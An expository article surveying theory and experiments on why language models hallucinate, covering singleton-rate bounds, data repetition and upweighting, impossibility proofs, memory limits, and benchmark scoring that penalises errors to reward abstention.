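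The uniformly random errors in the test are less realistic. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) grouped wrong programs by behavior and found that a few groups contained most of them. On a scale where 1 means evenly spread, the wrong programs scored between 0.40 and 0.65. In 12% of the problems with at least one correct sampled program, a wrong group had a higher estimated probability than every correct group.

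The theorem still holds when a model's mistakes cluster like this, because it uses random errors only in the test and doesn't assume that the model's own mistakes are random. But the bound can then be far below the model's actual error rate. For example, a model might repeat one popular myth in 30% of its output and otherwise be accurate. The myth is only one of a vast number of possible errors, so it almost never appears in the test. The misclassification rate and δ can then both be close to zero, which puts the bound close to zero even though the model is wrong 30% of the time.

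The Arbitrary Facts theorem also assumes that each question has only one correct answer, apart from "I don't know", and only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when a fact has several wordings, but their proof doesn't cover this case, and their general inequality can become very weak there.

For example, suppose a source always answers birthday questions and writes 99% of dates in one common format, with the rest spread over 99 rare formats. A model that has never seen a person's birthday guesses a date but copies this mix of formats. Since the test picks errors uniformly, 99% of the wrong answers in the test are in rare formats. The classifier accepts the common format, rejects the others and is right 99% of the time without knowing any birthdays. The theorem's lower bound on the model's error rate is then less than 2%, although more than 99% of the model's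 guesses are wrong.

The 2023 theorem avoids this problem by treating every wording of a date as the same answer, but doing so may be impractical for free text.

The general inequality's bound also becomes useless if even one of millions of prompts is a yes-or-no question. The |valid|/|errors| term uses the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, and a yes-or-no question has only one, so the term is at least 1. The multiple-choice theorem covers such questions only if the model can't abstain. A better approach is to apply the general inequality only to prompts with many wrong answers, but δ must then be small when measured on those prompts alone.

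In a commentary on OpenAI's summary of the work, Russ Abbott objects that it seems to confuse generating fluent language with generating valid statements. The theorem assumes that all the training texts are valid, so the two coincide in the training data. Abbott's distinction is a fair criticism of this assumption, which lecture notes from MIT (2026) also call unrealistic. But the notes agree with Kalai and colleagues that errors in the data should raise hallucination rates.

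Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their theory counts a biography as an error whether it has one wrong date or twenty. It also can't handle questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model replies about mobiles.

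## A laboratory test: varying the share of facts seen once

To compare the 2023 theorem with a real model, researchers need to know how often every fact occurs in the source of the training data, and nobody knows this for web text. Miao and Kearns got around this by building small worlds in which they chose the true facts and set their frequencies. They released the study in 2025 and published a revised version in a journal on February 19, 2026. Their models hallucinated more when more of the training examples were singletons. Deliberately repeating a few examples reduced hallucination in some models but increased it in others.

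### Setting the singleton rate

The first experiment used film facts from IMDb, an online film database. The 2025 version had 20,000 facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Miao and Kearns drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, a type of power law. They then picked 5,000 training examples at random from all the copies, returning each one before the next draw.

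In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a fact has more than x times the minimum number of copies is 1/x^γ. A smaller γ makes the counts more uneven. The most common 1% of facts have at least 3.2 times the minimum when γ = 4, and at least 100 times when γ = 1.

If all 20,000 facts were equally common, most of the 5,000 draws would land on different facts, and about 78% would be singletons. Singletons become scarce when a few facts have most of the copies, because most draws then repeat those facts. Lowering γ from 4 reduced the singleton rate from about 80% to almost zero, with the number of training examples fixed at 5,000.

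The amount of training data therefore can't explain a difference in hallucination, but the number of distinct facts still could, because a training set with many repeats contains fewer of them and gives the model less to learn.

### Film facts in a bigram model

A bigram model predicts each item from only the one before it. Miao and Kearns had it pick an actor, then a co-star who had followed that actor in the training data, and so on to the year. A statement counted as a hallucination only if it was not among the true facts, so a true fact missing from the training data would have counted as correct.

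In the journal version, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. The 2025 version had reported a similar, roughly linear increase, reaching 45% at a singleton rate of 80%.

Some of these errors have little to do with singletons. If two films in the training data share a genre and the model predicts the year from the genre alone, it can give one film the other's year. It would make the same mistake even if each film appeared a hundred times. Other things being equal, models that used more of the earlier items to make each prediction generally hallucinated less. A model that used all of them would only reproduce its training examples, so it would never hallucinate.

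A low γ makes such mix-ups rarer because a few facts dominate the data and there are few others to confuse them with, so hallucination would probably have fallen even if singletons played no part. When the researchers drew the numbers of copies from a normal distribution, the singleton rate stayed between about 70% and 90% and correlated much more weakly with hallucination. That may be because the counts were more even, or because the range of singleton rates was too narrow to show a relationship.

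### Why a slope of one half fits the theorem

The theorem's minimum hallucination rate is the singleton rate minus miscalibration and two smaller terms. A perfectly calibrated model's hallucination rate would therefore have to rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of singletons. The bigram model's rate rose by only about half a point, so miscalibration must have accounted for the rest. Ignoring the smaller terms, miscalibration must be at least 0.35 for a model with 80% singletons and 45% hallucination, and at least 0.50 for one with 100% singletons and 50% hallucination.

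Miao and Kearns could measure miscalibration because they had set the true frequencies. Miscalibration was low with few singletons and increased with more of them. The bigram model was about halfway between a calibrated model and one that only reproduces its training data, because it often recombined training examples but also copied many exactly.

The theorem is compatible with a slope of one half, but it would also have been compatible with 0.2 or 0.9, given the right amount of miscalibration. This makes the experiment a weak test of the bound, which the proof already establishes wherever its assumptions hold. It is more useful for measuring how far a model can be from perfect calibration, and so how much we can learn about the model from the singleton rate alone.

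The smaller terms also matter with 5,000 examples. At 99% confidence, the term for sampling error lowers the guaranteed minimum by about 10 percentage points.

### Invented biographies and two kinds of error

For the journal version, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, varying the singleton rate from 15.5% to 99.8%. T5 has one component that reads the input and another that writes the output, while GPT-2 continues a text, as the models behind today's chatbots do. Hallucination again tended to rise with the singleton rate.

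The researchers measured errors in free generation, where the content is left to the model, and in prompted recall, where the model has to supply a particular detail. The two error rates can differ widely. A calibrated model that has memorized every biography perfectly makes no errors in prompted recall but must still generate made-up people in free generation. A model that writes only about the few people it has learned best makes few errors in free generation but may fail on questions about everyone else.

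The 2023 theorem covers only free generation. Errors in prompted recall can also rise with the singleton rate, for the simpler reason that a model has had less training on facts it has seen once. In experiments on chemical formulas, Uzunoglu and colleagues tested a model on materials from its own training set and found that wrong formulas became more common as the share of singletons rose. Every correct formula had been in the training data, so missing facts can't explain those errors.

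In the 2025 version, Miao and Kearns also tested Gemini, Google's language model, by putting over 1,000 invented statements in its prompt. Hallucination rose as the singleton rate went from 10% to 90%. But every statement ended in a long random string, and a single miscopied character would have made the statement false, so some of these hallucinations may have been copying errors.

### Repeating a few examples on purpose

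If miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, a developer might reduce hallucination by making a model miscalibrated in the right way. In a method they call selective upweighting, Miao and Kearns repeat a small part of the training data so that the model becomes overconfident about it.

Suppose a bigram model has seen two films once each, and the films share nothing but their genre. It starts with either film half the time and then picks either year half the time, so half of its statements are false. Ten extra copies of the first film change the counts from 1 and 1 to 11 and 1. The model now starts with the first film 11 times out of 12 and picks that film's year 11 times out of 12. The share of true statements is

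(11/12)² + (1/12)² ≈ 85%,

so hallucination falls from 50% to 15%. Ten extra copies of both films would leave the proportions as they were, and hallucination would return to 50%.

The 2025 bigram experiment followed this pattern. Giving 312 of the 5,000 examples one extra copy each sharply raised miscalibration, which returned to its starting level once every example had an extra copy. Between those two points, hallucination fell by up to half, with the largest reductions at high singleton rates.

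The fine-tuned models gave mixed results. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut T5-small's hallucination rate by about 40% (from 50% to 30%, for example). In GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. GPT-2's design is closer to that of current chatbots, so its results are probably a better guide to how upweighting would affect them.

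An increase in hallucination does not contradict the theorem, because miscalibration lowers only the minimum rate, and a model can hallucinate more than that. Das and Srivastava point out that every hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting is a statement missing from the training data, so a model hallucinates less only if it moves probability from unseen false statements to something else. Upweighting helps when it moves that probability to facts in the training data.

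Other kinds of miscalibration increase hallucination. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, repeated the bigram test with statements about who ate what and where. They compared upweighting with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit each example's influence on the model. More noise steadily increased hallucination, because it gave some probability to combinations the model had never seen. Differential privacy also made GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, less accurate when it wrote articles about AI topics it had learned in fine-tuning. Under the stricter of two privacy settings, the share of claims that an automatic checker judged correct fell from 37.7% to 31.6%.

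Upweighting reduced hallucination less in this rerun than in the original. Ten extra copies of the chosen facts had only a modest effect, and repeating more facts did not always help more. One likely reason is that the training set had 200 statements drawn from only 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places. Each food appeared in an average of eight statements, which gave the model many chances to mix the statements up. The test is also too small for the theorem to guarantee anything, because the theorem needs true statements to be very rare and 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements were true.

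### What the model overproduces

The two-film example also shows a drawback of upweighting. The first film's share of the model's output rises from half to more than nine-tenths, so hallucination falls largely because the model has become repetitive.

The chance of getting the right year falls from 50% to 8% for someone who asks about the second film and rises to 92% for someone who asks about the first. A user who asks about both equally often still gets the right year half the time. A large drop in free-generation errors can therefore leave prompted recall no better on average.

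Larger models can use more context than a bigram model, so they need not make this trade-off. But a model trained on one biography ten times more often than the rest could still give that person's details in answers about other people. The developer also has to decide which facts to repeat.

### The dispute over duplicates

Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the common practice of removing as many duplicates as possible from training data. Removing duplicates makes the counts more even, and in their bigram experiment, hallucination was highest when the counts were most even. They propose putting selected duplicates back, possibly during post-training.

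Developers have good reasons for removing duplicates. According to *Merlin* (2026), a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages made models recite their training text about ten times less often. Reciting can expose private information or copyrighted text. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises several studies in which carefully removing duplicates also improved models' overall performance.

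Repeating training data can do a lot of harm. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web text. They reserved 10% of the training tokens for repeated documents and varied only how many times each of those documents appeared. A medium number of repeats did the most harm, raising the loss on new text by 1.0% to 4.2%. In the worst case, the largest model did no better than one trained without repeats on two-thirds of the compute.

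The most harmful number of repeats was about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. If that trend continued, ten repeats, the number used in selective upweighting, would do the most harm to a model with around 6 billion parameters. This estimate extends the trend well beyond the models tested, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that the trend cannot hold for very large models. Ten repeats of 5% of the examples would take up about a third of the training text while the repetition lasted, far more than the 10% in their experiments.

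Chudnovsky and colleagues measured how well models predict new text, not hallucination, so these results do not refute the case for upweighting. Upweighting is meant to make a model's probabilities less accurate, so some increase in loss is expected. Neither study measured both the increase in loss and the reduction in hallucination in a large pretrained model.

The two sides are also discussing different kinds of repetition. In the film and biography experiments, each training example carries one fact or one person's details, so removing copies of examples removes mentions of facts. On the web, a well-known fact appears in thousands of differently worded documents, most of which remain after a developer removes copies. Allen-Zhu and Li found that differently worded documents also teach a model more than exact copies do. A developer who wants to repeat certain facts could therefore add new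 wordings of them and still remove ordinary duplicates.

### From small models to pretraining

The experiments used small models, and Miao and Kearns fine-tuned models that had already learned from other text, whereas the theorem concerns a model whose training data all comes from one source. Fine-tuning can also cause errors. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model reached 93% accuracy on facts it already knew, then lost about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy stayed stable. This kind of forgetting might not affect the facts about invented people tested in the biography experiments, but it is a reason not to treat fine-tuning as small-scale pretraining.

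Both sets of training data also had a fixed format and only a few kinds of detail, so they can't show how singletons of one kind affect errors of another. The journal's named reviewers included the people who proved the theorem, and the 2025 version thanks Adam Kalai for helpful discussions. Reviewers who know the theorem that well could catch a misreading of it, but they are less independent judges of whether the experiments tested it severely enough.

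In the largest related test in 2026, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 12 billion and 20 billion parameters. Their results support the idea that calibration matters. When the 20-billion-parameter model made one pass over the reasoning examples used in the second stage of fine-tuning, its calibration error stayed about the same at every singleton rate, and the link between singletons and correct new formulas held. After three or five passes, calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and the link disappeared.

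In the same study, the results also depended on the source of the questions. When the test materials came from a later version of the database, at least 98% of the model's answers were formulas it had not seen in training, whatever the singleton rate. Hallucinations then fell as the singleton rate rose, because more of those unseen formulas were correct. Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not cover this case, because the test materials came from a different source than the training data.

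No published experiment yet appears to vary the singleton rate in pretraining and then measure hallucination. Uzunoglu and colleagues leave to future work how the singleton rate changes between pretraining and post-training, and whether the effects of one stage survive the next. Chudnovsky and colleagues already control repetition during pretraining. Researchers could add invented facts with known frequencies to such runs, then measure hallucination, prompted recall and loss in the same models.

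## Arguments that do not assume calibration: computability, limited memory and unseen statements

The lower bounds of 2023 and 2025 both subtract a measure of miscalibration, so they may guarantee little about a finished chatbot, which is usually less well calibrated than its base model. Other proofs do not assume calibration. They rely instead on limits to what programs can compute, what a model can store, or what anyone can know about statements missing from the training data. Their conclusions sound similar but differ greatly in how much they imply about real models.

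### Choosing the right answers to defeat a model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that answers every possible question, and the world as a function that assigns exactly one correct answer to each question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one of these infinitely many questions wrong. The wrong answer doesn't have to be plausible or confident.

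Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each question, and the models' answers in the cells. The correct answers are then chosen so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second question, and so on.

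| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model B | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | No |

The list of models can be infinite, as long as a program can generate it. Each stage of a model's training gets its own row, so further training doesn't help.

To make every model on the list wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to the nth question that differs from the answers of the first n models. The first model is then wrong about every question, and the second about every question except perhaps the first.

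In such a world, the truth depends on the models' answers, and nothing suggests that real birthdays or book titles do. A program can also compute the answers that defeat any particular model, so a different model could get them all right. The theorem shows that no single model can learn the truth in every possible world, but a model as simple as a lookup table could still be right about everyone's birthday in this one.

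Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to real models because the formal world is part of the real one. This argument is most convincing for tasks that need more computation than a model can do, and failing at those is very different from inventing a birthday. For example, listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^n steps, which is over a trillion for n = 40. Current models do far less work than that on a prompt of ordinary length, so they must fail at this task whatever their training data.

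Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers does not hallucinate, and that their main theorem does not cover models that use a search engine or a database. The theorem does cover a model that checks its own work, because the model and its checks together are just another program.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this theorem and prove a stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers can make every possible program wrong about infinitely many questions. But they argue that the practical concern is how often users encounter the errors.

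Suppose users ask the first question on an endless list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users see an error only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training method can make the probability of an error as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question. The training examples must be independent draws from the questions users ask, and their answers must be acceptable. The proof uses a program that memorises every example and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough examples, a user's question is almost certain to be among them.

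The number of examples required can be very large. Suppose questions use an alphabet of 27 characters, and just over 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long. The formula in the proof then requires about 10^34 examples for 99% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this exponential growth unless it uses some regularity in language. They don't claim that real models need so much data. They argue that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

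This reply is compatible with the singleton bound, because Suzuki's team lets the training set grow until it lacks almost nothing. The singleton rate then approaches zero, and so does the minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model. Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to a training set of a given size, which may lack many facts that a much larger one would include.

How much larger the set would have to be depends on the tail of the distribution. Under the power laws described at the start, cutting the singleton rate from 20% to 2% takes 100 times as much data if the tail is moderately heavy (α = 0.5) and 10 billion times as much if it is very heavy (α = 0.9).

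Suzuki and colleagues say Kalai and Vempala's result applies when the training data and the real world have different distributions. This is misleading, because the training data in that theorem are a fair but incomplete sample from the source.

The memorising program is also an odd example of a hallucinating model. The proof counts an empty string as an error, but an empty string is closer to "I don't know" than to a confident falsehood. Like a model that only recites its training text, the program avoids inventing answers by being badly miscalibrated.

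### Bloom filters and the cost of rejecting every falsehood

A model may be trained on every fact and still lack the memory to store them all exactly. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare such a model to a Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether an item belongs to a set.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts it into an apparently random position in the row. The program then sets the bits at those positions to 1. Adding "apple" might set bits 2 and 7, and adding "pear" might set bits 4 and 9. To check an item later, the program looks at that item's positions and accepts it only if all of those bits are 1. If "plum" maps to bits 2 and 9, the program accepts it, although nobody added it. A Bloom filter therefore never rejects an item that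 was added, but it sometimes accepts one that wasn't.

Tolerating these mistakes saves a lot of space. Storing a set of 10,000 random 13-digit numbers exactly takes about 31 bits per number. The best possible filter that wrongly accepts 1% of numbers outside the set needs only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per number. The filter would need no more space if the numbers had 100 digits, whereas exact storage would need far more.

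A filter with a low rate of false acceptance can still accept many falsehoods. With 10 bits per stored number, the best filter accepts only about one in a thousand wrong numbers. But there are 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers, so it would accept about 10 billion wrong ones along with the 10,000 right ones.

### Why forgetting is worse than accepting some falsehoods

In Guo and Li's theorem, the items are facts with no pattern, and the model gives every plausible statement a score for how likely it is to be true. They assume a closed world, in which any statement outside the training data counts as false. No facts are missing from the training data, so the argument does not use the singleton rate.

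They measure errors with logarithmic loss, which is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a falsehood with score x. When facts are very rare among plausible statements, they prove that there is only one best way to use a limited memory. The model gives every fact the same score, gives a fraction q of the falsehoods that score too, and gives all the other falsehoods a score of zero. The memory this requires is

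log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

With 4 bits per fact, q is 1/16. The table compares this strategy with two alternatives by total loss, which is the average loss on facts plus the average loss on falsehoods.

| Strategy | Memory per fact | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Give every fact and 1 in 16 falsehoods a score of 94% | 4 bits | 0.24 |
| Store half the facts in 8 bits each and forget the rest | 4 bits | 0.97 |
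| Give every statement a score of 50% | None | 1.39 |

Forgetting half the facts lets the model store the others more precisely, so it confidently accepts only one falsehood in 256. But it can't distinguish the forgotten facts from the remaining falsehoods. Scoring them all at zero would incur a very large penalty on the forgotten facts, so the model does best by giving everything it doesn't recognise a score of about 33%, which incurs a moderate penalty on nearly every falsehood.

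Under the best strategy, some falsehoods get exactly the same score as the facts, so no score threshold can remove them without also removing the facts.

That shared score isn't always high. If training penalised errors on falsehoods 20 times as heavily as errors on facts, the best shared score in this example would be 44%. The theorem explains why a model confuses some falsehoods with facts, but the model's confidence in them also depends on how training weights the two kinds of error.

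Guo and Li also consider models that only accept or reject each statement. With 6.6 bits per fact, used optimally, such a model could recognise every fact and accept 1% of falsehoods, or recognise half the facts and accept only 0.0025% of falsehoods. But as the number of plausible statements grows, reducing false acceptance to zero requires either unlimited memory or a model that rejects everything.

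### Tests with random strings and book numbers

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. At each step, the models saw all of these strings, labelled true, and an equal number of new random strings, labelled false. Training lasted 30,000 steps, so no fact was rare.

The three models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. When they gave the true strings consistently high scores, they scored some of the false ones just as high. Judging by how well the scores separated true strings from false ones, the models stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their level of error. They stored close to 2 bits per parameter, like Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

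Giving more weight to the true strings during training sharply increased false acceptance. When the weight was low, the scores for both kinds of string were more spread out than the theory predicts. Guo and Li attribute this to the design of the network.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, on sets of 10,000 facts using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. Some runs used random 13-digit numbers, and others used real ISBNs (book identification numbers) from the Open Library catalogue. The false ISBNs started with the same four digits as real ones and had valid check digits.

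Some false numbers again scored as high as true ones. Across 12 runs, the information stored was 14% to 22% above the minimum, and the results were similar for ISBNs and random numbers. Pretraining sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off. The new parameters held only about 3 bits per fact, which by the formula means that the model accepts roughly one false number in ten.

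In both tests, the models learned from examples labelled true or false, whereas pretraining mostly consists of predicting unlabelled text. The tests show that a model with too little memory accepts falsehoods when it has to judge them, but they do not measure how often it would produce them when answering a question. Some of the ISBNs labelled false under the closed-world assumption may also belong to real books outside the chosen 10,000.

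It is also unclear how short of memory large models are. The earlier capacity estimates suggest that the largest ones have plenty of room, but Guo and Li argue that much less is available for arbitrary facts. Training tends to limit pure memorisation, and patterns in language take priority.

As evidence, they cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was right roughly 40% of the time on people who appeared four times in its training data. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, and it wrote fluent false profiles instead of leaving the details out. This fits the competition for capacity that Gu's team found, but it doesn't measure how much capacity a frontier model uses for rare facts. If models do lack capacity for these facts, letting them look facts up should help.

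### Nearly everything new is false

Das and Srivastava use Kalai and Vempala's setting, where some facts are missing from the training data, but drop the assumption of calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

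Suppose there are a billion unseen statements, and at most 10,000 of them are expected to be true. Each then has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. By the same reasoning as in the 2023 proof, on average at most 0.001% of the model's probability on unseen statements goes to true ones, however the model spreads it.

The share could be larger in a particular world, if the model happens to guess well. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it exceeds 100 times its maximum average, or 0.1%, is at most 1%. With at least 99% confidence, then, at least 99.9% of the probability on unseen statements is hallucination. The general formula is

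hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ·|U|)),

where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen statements. Here δ is the chance that the bound fails, which is 0.01 in the example, and not the measure of miscalibration in the 2025 theorem.

If a model gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements, at least 9.99% of its output is false at this confidence level, whether or not the model is calibrated. Calibration matters in Kalai and Vempala's theorem because it forces a model to generate unseen statements when facts are missing from its training data.

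A second bound gives more certainty but a much lower rate. In the same example, there is at least a 99.999% chance that the hallucination rate is at least 1/10,001 of the innovation rate. If the model gives no unseen statement more than that share of its innovation rate, 10,000 true statements can receive at most 10,000/10,001 of it, and the rest goes to falsehoods. If the model gives one statement more than that share, that statement is almost certainly false.

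Both results depend heavily on the assumption that a model can't tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true. Das and Srivastava show that the guarantee weakens if some are up to r times as likely to be true as the average. In the example, it falls from 99.9% to 90% with r = 100 and disappears with r = 1,000. Like the 2023 theorem, both results therefore exclude sums and anything else a model can work out from what it has learned, and they don't show that new ideas are nearly always wrong.

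#### Measuring innovation

A developer can estimate the innovation rate directly by generating text and checking how much of it is absent from the training data. Das and Srivastava first did this with invented biographies like those of Miao and Kearns, using n-gram models, which predict each item from the n − 1 items before it. Every new biography was false, as expected for random details. Models where n was 4 or more rarely produced anything new.

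They also trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews and generated new text. A human and four language models each labeled a text as a hallucination if it could not be a review. For each set of labels, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate.

This is weak evidence about false facts. Simple n-gram models often produce gibberish, which fails the test because it doesn't read like a review, not because it makes a false claim. A modern language model could write thousands of new reviews that pass. It could also reword a known fact, which would count as innovation if the developer compared only the wording. Das and Srivastava partly address this with a second measure, which ignores texts very similar in meaning to a training example and gave similar results.

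They suggest that a model with a search tool can be treated as one system, whose known statements include everything it can look up. Such a system may still innovate, which would help explain why search doesn't eliminate hallucination. Feedback on which outputs are true could reduce hallucination without reducing innovation, because the model would have some basis for choosing among unseen statements.

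### Avoiding errors while covering everything

Reciting known statements avoids errors but produces nothing new. In research on language generation in the limit, a learner sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language, which belongs to a known list of languages, and must generate valid strings it hasn't seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner can eventually stop making errors for any countable list, but it may then produce only a tiny part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most interesting lists, no model that generates text token by token can both avoid errors and cover every unseen valid string. Suppose the valid strings are either all the integers or all the integers above some unknown minimum. A learner that never goes below the smallest number it has seen makes no errors,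 but it leaves out valid numbers if there is no minimum. If it goes lower, it may be wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues show that adding examples labelled as invalid makes it possible to achieve both goals for any countable list. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds a similar conflict when the learner also has to cover the language promptly, and concludes that hallucination can then be minimised but not eliminated. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct an uncountable collection of languages for which no learner can guarantee covering more than a vanishing share of the language, even if it makes unlimited errors.

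## Abstention: whether finished models can stop guessing

Kalai and colleagues hold that only base models have to hallucinate. Their example of a model that doesn't is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. It answers questions on the list, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates if the list has no errors.

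This program, like a model that only recites its training text, avoids errors by being badly miscalibrated, so it doesn't contradict the theorems. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a finished model that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated.

"Calibration" has two meanings here. In the theorems, it describes how closely a model's output matches the text it learned from. In discussions of chatbots, it usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and abstaining well depends on this second kind. A model that declines to guess a birthday because it puts its chance of being right at 1 in 365 has accurate confidence, even though its output no longer resembles the text.

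Post-training can weaken calibration, as it did for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test in 2023. That result doesn't show that the finished model hallucinated less, because a model can also lose calibration by becoming overconfident.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a model guessed random dates for 3,650 birthdays it didn't know, it would earn about 10 points and give about 3,640 false answers.

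The scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, methods and model versions. A version that guesses therefore has an advantage over one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models "always in exam mode" and explains why hallucination persists after post-training.

To see how common this kind of scoring is, they examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards popular in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may also favour guessing, because its ten-point scale gives an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6. This is a small survey of well-known tests, and several cover mathematics, programming or following instructions instead of factual recall.

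One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect result.

Accuracy alone can hide differences in how often models guess. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

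GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy when Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. So only about 9% of the answers it had previously withheld were right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to give. This estimate is rough because the model answered the questions afresh each time, but it suggests that GPT-5-mini was fairly good at choosing when to abstain.

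### Setting a penalty for errors

A test can remove the incentive to guess by deducting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test should set

L = t/(1 − t).

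A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at about 67%. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets the penalty L to 0, so any guess is worthwhile.

An equivalent method gives partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

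Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many other tests reward guessing. They also want each question to state its penalty, a format they call an open rubric.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the right amount of caution depends on how much harm an error could do. A made-up expansion of an acronym may do little harm, while a wrong weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that abstains often will score better when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains will score better when it is low. If the test states the penalty, one model can do well in both cases by adjusting how often it abstains.

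### Testing stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tried the idea in 2026 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They wanted to know which scoring rules would reward a developer for adding a consistency check, a simple protection against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

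The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

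The check removed between a third and about two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

The check works well on arbitrary facts because random guesses rarely agree. A model that picks birthdays at random would repeat its first answer only once in 365 attempts. But the check can't catch a mistake the model makes every time, such as repeating a popular myth. These mistakes probably account for many of the errors that remained.

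The researchers then added a scoring rule to each question. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the check raised all four models' average scores by 0.03 to 0.12 points per question. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

The check raised scores even when the researchers deducted a point for each error without telling the models. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, and the other three models also gained. Penalising errors is therefore enough to reward using the check.

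Stating the rule also lets models adapt to it. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the instructions told it to guess. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.22 when the instructions stated a penalty of 1 point and 0.02 when the penalty was hidden.

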